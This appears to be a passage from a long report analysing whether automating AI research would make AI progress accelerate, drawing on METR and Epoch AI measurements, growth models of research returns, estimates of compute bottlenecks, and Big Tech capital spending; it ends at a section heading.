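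This is good evidence of an earlier acceleration. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's comparison period for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after that change. If both findings are right and the two indices are comparable, progress at Anthropic is now about 3.6 times as fast as frontier progress was between 2022 and 2024. The timing also makes it less likely that METR picked an unusually slow period, at least for the industry as a whole.

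The acceleration in 2024 weakens the case that AI caused the one in late 2025. Progress almost doubled in speed in 2024, around the time that companies began to use more reinforcement learning and let models think for longer. People made those changes when models were far worse at research than they are today. Another improvement in method could have had a similar effect in late 2025, and METR's own view of that period does not rule this out.

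Time horizons give a rough outside check on the more recent change. Epoch AI found that their growth had sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten METR's original doubling time of seven months to about five. METR's figure in November 2026 was 3.6 months, a further speed-up by a factor of about 1.4. These measurements include models from several companies, and the result agrees with METR's estimate for all developers. Time horizons and AECI share the weakness of relying mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check.

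Public data cannot yet confirm the larger figure for Anthropic. Epoch AI's April study came only six months after the suspected change, and the models that did most to raise METR's estimate above the earlier 1.7 were still unreleased in October. Once Anthropic releases them, or successors at least as strong, Epoch AI can add them to its index using scores that Anthropic did not produce.

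## Growth models of research that improves its own researchers

Progress at Anthropic has sped up while people still lead the research and the company keeps adding chips. Whether progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips is a separate question, which researchers study with growth models from economics. In these models, better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, but the easy improvements tend to come first, so each further one takes more work.

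Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The papers make the algorithms more efficient, so the same chips can run more copies of the researcher. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, the second takes six and the third takes 18. One researcher needs two months for the first doubling, two researchers need three months for the second, and four need four and a half months for the third. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

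If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. If this pattern continued forever, all the doublings would fit into eight months, and efficiency would become infinite. In reality, progress would slow as algorithms approached physical limits. Doublings get faster only if each takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce.

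### The law of motion

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate a more general formula, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, meaning how much they achieve with a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

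The exponent λ sets the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same result. At a given A, doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times the research input (2^(1/0.3)) if λ is 0.3, and four times if λ is 0.5, the value Cotra used in her tenfold estimate for Anthropic's researchers.

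The exponent φ describes whether ideas get harder to find. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers improves A by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0.5, the same number of researchers improves A at half the original percentage rate once A has quadrupled.

Once AI does the research on fixed chips, the number of researchers depends on the algorithms. If twice the efficiency lets the chips run twice as many copies, R is proportional to A, and

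growth rate of A ∝ A^(φ + λ − 1).

Progress accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as requiring that

r = λ / (1 − φ)

be greater than 1. Here r is the returns to research. When research input grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

### Just above and just below the line

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares two cases with φ = 0.5 and gives all times as multiples of the first doubling time.

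| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | 7% longer |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 0.5 | 2 |
| Time for all later doublings to finish | 15 | never |

One case reaches infinity after 15 times the length of the first doubling and the other slows down forever, but they look fairly similar for a long time. Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling took a month, all ten would take between seven and eight months in the accelerating case and about 14 in the slowing one. At one doubling every eight months, Epoch AI's estimate for language models up to 2023, they would take almost seven years.

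The initial speed therefore matters as much as whether r is above or below 1. Forethought guesses that full automation could cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two months. Cutting it to one month means progressing six times as fast, which takes about 20 times the research input if λ is 0.6 and almost 400 times if λ is 0.3.

Forethought expects the extra input to be available, because the chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and perhaps millions within a few years. However, the first AI systems that can do all the research might take thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

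The value of λ also affects how quickly progress accelerates, even when r stays the same. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last if λ is 1, but only about 3% less if λ is 0.3. An estimate of r alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an acceleration would take months or decades.

The formula also assumes that better algorithms help the automated researchers immediately, although training a new frontier model can take months. Forethought suggests that companies could use part of each gain to shorten training runs. After a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency, for example, a company could train in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Better prompts and agent software don't need a new training run. These are reasonable grounds to expect training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, but nobody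 has tested how much progress could continue this way.

### Estimating returns from past research

The formula applies to human researchers too, so we can estimate r from past progress. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency rises by 30% a year while the number of researchers rises by 20%, r is about 1.5. This works well when both have grown steadily for a long time.

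Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers improve. They converted the program's rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency gains, meaning reductions in the computing it needed to play equally well. They measured research input by the number of tests contributors ran each day to see whether a change helped. From 255 measurements of efficiency, they estimated that λ was 0.39 and 1 − φ was 0.48, so r was about 0.83. If chess programs did this research themselves, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last, much like the slower case in the table. But the standard error of r is 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value of 1 or slightly more.

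Simply dividing Stockfish's 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests would have given an r of 2.4. The two methods disagree because Stockfish had not settled into steady growth. With an r of 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual improvement, so Stockfish was improving much faster than it could have sustained.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published papers on the subject:

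| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they don't account for the possibility that the number of authors is the wrong measure of research input. A single rate of improvement isn't enough to estimate λ and φ separately. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so the estimate gives almost no information about how quickly progress would accelerate.

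More data may not solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues also examined US productivity from 1948 to 2014, a standard example in the debate over whether ideas are getting harder to find. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the 67 years of data provided only about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ was zero, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference. Studies of AI face the same difficulty, because algorithms have improved quickly while the numbers of researchers and chips have also grown quickly.

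Forethought starts from these estimates and adds a rough one for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer-science degrees in the United States grew by about 7%, which implies an r of 4. Forethought then raises its estimates to allow for post-training and for abilities that no earlier model had, each of which could plausibly double r. Its resulting best guess is an r between 1 and 4.

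That guess describes a period when computing power was growing fast. The extra chips may have made the discoveries possible by allowing more and larger experiments. Researchers may also have kept finding easy improvements at each new scale of training, and those improvements would stop if the scale stopped growing. Forethought therefore lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the stock of chips is fixed. The adjustments in both directions are judgement calls, and the final range is consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down.

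A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, uses a central estimate of 1.2. It relies heavily on the figures from Erdil and colleagues, as Forethought did, so its similar result is not independent confirmation.

### Research that also needs experiments

So far R has been a single quantity, as if more thinking could always produce more research. But automated researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a better algorithm does not add any. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore split research input into experiment compute K and thinking L:

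R = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight of experiment compute, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between thinking and experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas version, R = K^γ × L^(1−γ). With K fixed and L growing in proportion to A, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on σ:

| Elasticity σ | Progress keeps accelerating if | Result with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5 |
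|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Slows down |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | Slows down, since 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Speeds up, since 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

When σ is above 1, thinking can eventually supply almost all of the research input, and the condition is the same as before. When σ is exactly 1, only part of the research input grows. With the values in the table, each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last. Progress would accelerate only if the weight of experiment compute were below one sixth.

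When σ is below 1, extra thinking soon stops helping. For example, if σ is 0.5, the weights are equal, and research starts with one unit each of thinking and experiments, infinite thinking would only double R. With λ at 0.6, that makes progress at most 1.5 times as fast, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find.

The remaining exception is the case where φ exceeds 1, so that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. Progress would then also accelerate without limit with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

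An important objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm efficient enough to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, which would let every researcher with a laptop run experiments at that scale. If every improvement increases effective K and effective L by the same factor, both inputs grow in proportion to A. The condition for acceleration is then φ + λ > 1 again, whatever the value of σ.

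The NanoGPT speedrun illustrates this effect. One training run took 45 minutes in May 2024 and 6.7 seconds with Brunborg's record of October 2026, so the same machine can run about 400 times as many experiments. But the speedrun's target has stayed the same. An AI company uses better algorithms mostly to build more capable models, and it may have to test new ideas on models close to the frontier, which keeps moving. If it does, better algorithms don't increase the number of useful experiments.

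### Two estimates on opposite sides of 1

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assume that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and compute that produces a given amount of research. Under this assumption, σ is roughly the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

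The first estimate, which treats each unit of compute as equally useful in every year, puts σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so thinking could easily replace experiments. The second, which counts how many experiments at the scale of a frontier model a company could run, puts σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, research needs a fixed mix of thinking and experiments, so extra thinking doesn't speed it up without more experiments.

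A simplified case shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages and staff numbers stay the same, and a company doubles its spending on compute. Wages have then doubled relative to the price of compute, and compute per employee has quadrupled, so σ is 2. The company seems to be using compute as a cheap substitute for staff.

Now suppose frontier models have also become four times as large. A frontier experiment needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much as before. The company's doubled budget therefore buys the same number of experiments per employee as at the start. The company kept that ratio even though experiments became more expensive, so σ is 0. The extra spending that seemed to replace staff with compute only covered the higher cost of the same kind of research.

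Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. They have better data for the first, but they point out that adding the size of frontier training to the equation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version were right.

The data are too weak to decide the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' experiment compute, so they took a ratio from one press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant. It also means the second equation largely explains training compute with itself, because the dependent variable is a third of training compute divided by headcount, and training compute is also an explanatory variable. An estimate near zero is therefore much less surprising.

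The other figures are flawed too, because the headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave similar results, with σ high in the first version and close to zero or negative in the second. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. So even the evidence that thinking can easily replace experiments depends on how they calculated that price.

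An estimate from these years might also be a poor guide to what automated researchers could do, because companies were choosing among moderate changes in their mix of people and chips, and none had a million extra researchers. Automated researchers might get better at predicting large training runs from small ones. If a company can learn as much from a run with a thousandth of the compute, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same total compute. In the model, a one-time gain of this kind does not change the conditions for acceleration, but continual gains would loosen the limit imposed by compute. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, though predicting how a known method will scale is easier than finding out whether a new one works.

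### Capability and efficiency

The models so far also assume that enough weak researchers can match a few excellent ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough first-year computer-science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, instead divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do.

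AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much research it produces per unit of inference compute on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a large surplus of one kind of work cannot make up for a shortage of another.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks very quickly, but people still have to do the rest, which limits progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips have to run them all, leaving less computing power for each. With a fixed number of chips and human staff, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Tadepalli measures each with its own version of r, and the lower value determines the long-run result.

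In this model, the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks quickly enough. The model can therefore use current trends instead of guesses about what would happen after AI had taken over all the research.

### How fast capability and efficiency are improving

To estimate the returns on efficiency, Tadepalli combines four measurements of how quickly AI needs less computing for the same performance. Together they imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT. Dividing the continuous growth rates gives

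r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to its horizon and none beyond it, then asks how much of people's working time goes into longer tasks. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining work. About 46% of the growth in horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from more training compute, so only the algorithmic share counts when the supply of chips is fixed. The resulting returns on capability are 3.45, well above 1.

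To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range:

| | Baseline estimate of r | 95% interval in simulations | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and in the last 7% both were too slow. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not a real-world probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

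The capability figure of 3.45 is uncertain. It relies on an estimate of how much work lies in long tasks, which comes from just 15 of METR's tasks that took people more than four hours. Using all the tasks longer than one hour would cut the returns to about 1.4. The returns would also fall to about 1.3 if the different kinds of research work could not replace one another at all. With both changes they would be about 0.5, and progress would eventually slow down. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they may be a poor sample of the research that people would be left doing. Choosing which question to study, for instance, could take a person only ten minutes and still be hard for AI.

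Efficiency is still the larger source of doubt. Knowing its true rate of growth would remove 45% of the variation in whether the simulations accelerated, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. The share of simulations that accelerated rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

The four measurements behind the efficiency figure disagree widely. The one closest to the growth model's input uses the prices of openly available language models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. On its own it would put r at 1.36, but it covers few models over a short period. For another, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was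 independent of training compute. Using only the rate of that 2.6-fold gain would put r at about 0.1.

Tadepalli gives the second measurement a weight of one sixth and the first a weight of one half. That is defensible, because Gundlach and colleagues measured training efficiency, while the model requires the cost of running AI researchers. But if the supply of chips is fixed, gains that grow only with larger training runs might stop. The same worry led Forethought to lower its estimate, so the low figure may deserve more weight. An Epoch AI estimate for language models, which Tadepalli cites for comparison, supports a higher figure, with r at 1.89 and a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

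The model also treats an AI with better research taste than any person as just a more efficient worker on a task that people can already do. If better judgement let the AI skip most experiments, the model could understate how much progress would accelerate.

### Putting experiments back in

Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model, so the 49% figure applies to automated researchers who never have to wait for a GPU to test an idea.

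Figures in Tadepalli's appendix allow a rough correction. About two thirds of research spending goes on compute, and compute spending has grown 3.7-fold a year. If research input includes experiments as well as staff, it has grown at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. The same improvement in efficiency then took more input, so r falls to 0.92/1.15, or 0.80.

This figure still depends on better algorithms reducing the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for thinking. If useful experiments instead have to keep up with the frontier, the compute they need won't fall. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, only the third of research input that consists of thinking would then grow, and the number to compare with 1 would be about 0.27.

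The first result could easily be wrong, since using only the measurement from model prices would raise 0.80 to 1.02. The second is much harder to overturn, because progress would accelerate in that case only if efficiency grew about 30-fold a year, and the top of Tadepalli's range is about 7.5-fold. Both results apply only while the stock of chips stays fixed, and AI companies are buying more.

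## The argument that compute spending would set the pace

If AI systems did all the research, a company that wanted more researchers would buy chips instead of hiring people. Compute spending might then set the pace of progress. This argument assumes that AI does research as well as people do, that AI researchers, experiments and final training runs all need chips, and that nothing else is scarce. If these assumptions hold, the amount of research a company can do depends on how much compute it buys and how good its software is.

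Several economic models contain parts of the argument. Whitfill and Wu write the labour available to a company as

L = H + A × I/c,

where H is the human staff, A the quality of the algorithms, I the inference compute, and c the compute that one AI researcher needs at the start. Once AI researchers greatly outnumber people, H hardly matters. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the compute for training, for experiments and for AI researchers as separate inputs, and add that better models earn money that can buy more of all three. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go furthest by making experiment compute the only research input.

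### What twice the chips would buy

In the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, research input is R = √(E × L), where E is experiment compute and L is labour. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of each, so R is 100. If it doubles its chips and keeps the same people, R rises to √(200 × 100), or about 141. If AI models running on the chips do the labour instead, doubling the chips doubles both E and L, and R rises to 200.

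Different weights, or a different elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, would change the 41% but not the doubling, because doubling both amounts to adding a second copy of the whole research department. The two copies will sometimes do the same work, though, so progress may not double.

The company also has to divide its chips between experiments and AI researchers, and with equal weights the best split is half and half. A company with 100 units that puts 80 into experiments gets √(80 × 20), or 40, instead of the 50 it would get from an even split. Real companies started far from an even split. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. (Whitfill and Wu had assumed a much smaller share for experiments.) In July 2026, OpenAI reported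 that the share of research compute spent on running its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

The table sets the returns to research, r, at 1, following a rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, so in the long run algorithms improve as fast as research input grows. The first column uses an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the second halves that growth rate.

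| Who does the research | Yearly gain in algorithms if chips grow 3.3-fold | If chips grow 1.8-fold | If chips stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with staff tripling every year | 3.1-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| AI, with an elasticity below 1 | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold | Fades out |
| AI, with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights | 10.9-fold | 3.3-fold | Fades out |

A company with human researchers can keep improving its algorithms by hiring, even if it cannot get more chips. With AI researchers, growth in chips determines growth in everything else. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, automation barely changes the long-run rate of progress, because research staff had already been growing almost as fast as chips. Automation could still bring a large jump at the beginning.

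### When the software is enough

These figures are based on the assumption that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for useful experiments. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, progress on a fixed stock of chips would then accelerate only if r were above 2. If experiments also came to need less compute, r would only have to be above 1.

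In either case, more chips would bring each advance forward, but progress would accelerate even if a company bought no more. If doubling the research input makes progress 1.41 times as fast, a company with twice the chips would advance as far in about eight and a half months as it otherwise would in a year.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to this point. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, progress keeps accelerating only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no uplift then and a fourfold uplift by 2026, as Anthropic's staff reported, research effort rose by 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise effort by only about half.

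Even the 9% gain per point is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their uplift and research also needs experiments. If labour and experiments are weighted equally, quadrupling labour only doubles research input, a gain of about 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest gain.

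The calculation leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, revenue buys chips, and chips help make better models. A feedback loop fades out if its strength is below 1. The algorithms alone might have a strength of 0.6 and the spending alone 0.5, but together they would exceed 1, and progress would accelerate. Unlike an acceleration from software alone, this one would need the spending to continue.

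### If experiments were the only input

Whitfill and colleagues show that if experiments are the only research input, METR's time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve theirs. They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability by seven years.

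One test of part of the model was a comparison of language models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose roughly in a straight line with compute, at a similar slope in both families. This supports the claim that more training compute helps when the algorithms stay the same, but it does not show that research needs only experiments, which is the assumption that matters here.

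Events since then don't fit strict proportionality well. The doubling time of horizons has fallen from seven months to 3.6, so under strict proportionality compute would have had to start growing almost twice as fast. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Compute still matters, and Google DeepMind partly credited extra compute for its above-trend model. But better ideas or better use of researchers can also change the pace.

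### Gains that grow with the training run

Some algorithmic improvements save more computing on large training runs than on small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined saving was only a factor of 7.9 because the improvements overlap.

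They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. One was the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The other was the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) for a transformer trained with compute C, and more slowly, as C^(−β), for an LSTM, then the transformer's saving grows in proportion to

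C^(1 − β/α).

Gundlach and colleagues extended this curve to the training runs of 2023 and got a 352-fold saving. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplied the saving by 3.7. All the improvements that save the same proportion at every size multiplied it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, roughly half the figure that Tadepalli used for the growth model in the previous section. On a logarithmic scale, the first two improvements, whose savings depend on size, account for 88% of the total.

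Some of the past progress that looked like a return on research came from spending more on compute. Suppose a company had trained the same modern design every year on a growing budget. Its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, even though nobody had discovered anything, but would show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from networks with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two size-dependent improvements still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, also tested whether the exponents had changed and found a negligible effect, using published results from many models that differed in other ways too.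 Gundlach and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence that LSTMs and transformers scale differently, though not of how large the difference is in frontier models.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what such gains could mean for an automated company. In it, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further has no effect until the company gets more chips. If T then doubles to 20 and A is at least 20, capability rises to 400.

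Real algorithms need not have such a hard ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that when algorithmic progress depends on size, it can raise capability more at a large fixed compute budget than at a small one. An AI company with a fixed but enormous number of chips could therefore still benefit from the next idea as good as the transformer. Old ideas have gained value as chips accumulated, but that history doesn't show that new ideas are useless without more chips.

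### Whether small models can reveal big ideas

If the best ideas look useless on small models, automated researchers would need large experiments to find them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, argues that this has usually been true. He and his colleagues divided past improvements into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three improvements of the first kind together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson estimates that the transformer reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and he attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to improvements of the second kind.

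The classification relied partly on the published literature, and the team didn't test the improvements at several sizes. Nearly all the compute-dependent gain comes from the transformer and its derivatives, so there is little more than one historical example. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer already had a large advantage in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A researcher with a modest budget could have seen that it was better, and a series of small runs would have suggested that its lead would grow.

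Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, similarly objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford many runs at frontier scale. Josephson replies that today's experiments are small only relative to frontier training runs. A test on hundreds of H100s now counts as small, but a few years ago it would have been a very large experiment.

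The Chinese company DeepSeek developed good methods despite a shortage of chips. Its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1. But according to Josephson, the methods that helped most work best at large scale. DeepSeek had less compute than its American rivals but enough to find and use those methods.

All this supports a weaker version of the argument. Automated researchers probably need medium-sized experiments to recognise the most valuable ideas, and those experiments will probably have to grow with frontier models, but not every test has to run at full scale.

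### How far thinking could stretch the same experiments

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labour. Forethought concluded that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

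Progress can speed up a lot even with a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that if the elasticity is about 0.83, unlimited superhuman labour would make progress at most about 30 times as fast. The table applies the same formula to the 900-fold case, with equal weights and experiment compute held fixed.

| Elasticity between thinking and experiments | Research input with 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
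|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 30 times | No limit |

Chips set the long-run pace in the first two rows, but a one-time tenfold jump would still matter a great deal. The existing data don't show which row is right, because one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity is higher than the value in every row and the other is lower.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replies to the bottleneck argument by comparing imaginary companies. One of them, AutomatedCorp, has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human researcher and 50 times as fast. The essay's best guess is that it would move about 20 times as fast as an ordinary AI company. The essay argues that anyone who doubts this should explain why an ordinary company would suffer so much from slower researchers if it would gain so little from faster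 ones.

Sceptics can reasonably answer that when experiments are the scarcer input, extra thinking brings diminishing returns, so losing some of it slows research more than gaining the same amount speeds it up. The comparison is still useful because sceptics must then explain why today's ratio of researchers to chips should already be near the point where more thinking stops helping.

### Time, data and judgement

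More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they can shorten a single run only so far. If an idea needs a month of training, and the next idea depends on the result, ten such steps take ten months. A company could run a thousand such chains at once without finishing any of them sooner. Faster training algorithms, or better predictions from early results, would shorten each chain more than extra spending would.

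Data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages and better practice problems. They suggest that filtering gives a one-time gain, while AI could help produce practice problems indefinitely. This approach works for problems whose answers a program can check. For abilities that depend on new observations of the world, such as handling objects, a company may be able to collect data only as fast as people and machines move.

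AI might also speed up only some parts of model building. Suppose a training method has two parts that each use half the compute. If AI cuts one part's compute to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the method becomes only about twice as efficient. Improvements that take little compute to check, such as faster inference, could come quickly and then run out, while slower work on new designs limited overall progress.

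Judgement may be the scarcest resource, at least at first. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that if compute is scarce, people inside AI companies will keep fighting over which research directions get it. With more chips, each choice matters less because a company can pursue more ideas at once. But automated researchers would propose far more ideas, and the people or models choosing among them would have to keep up.

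### What the money buys

AI companies depend on a few very large firms for much of their compute. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%*). Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). These plans total up to $740 billion, 1.8 times the 2025 figure, though not all of it is for AI.

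The firms can't sustain this growth for long. Another four years of it would take the total to about $7.8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that the building boom had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their operations bring in. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

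Spending can also grow faster than the compute it buys. When chip production can't keep up with demand, companies bid up the price of chips. Todd notes that rental prices, which had been falling about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026. At the higher price, the same budget rents 23% fewer chips. Todd expects the price to move towards the value of the work an AI can do on a chip. When he wrote, an H100 rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten copies of a model like GPT-5, while an office worker in the United States costs about $50 an hour. If models become good enough to replace such workers, AI companies will have to outbid every other business that wants chips to run those models.

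A company that already owns its chips is partly protected, but it gives up more income by using them for research instead of renting them out. Investors' expectations matter as much as revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment pays for most of what AI companies spend, so a loss of confidence could slow research even while the models were improving.

### Who would lead

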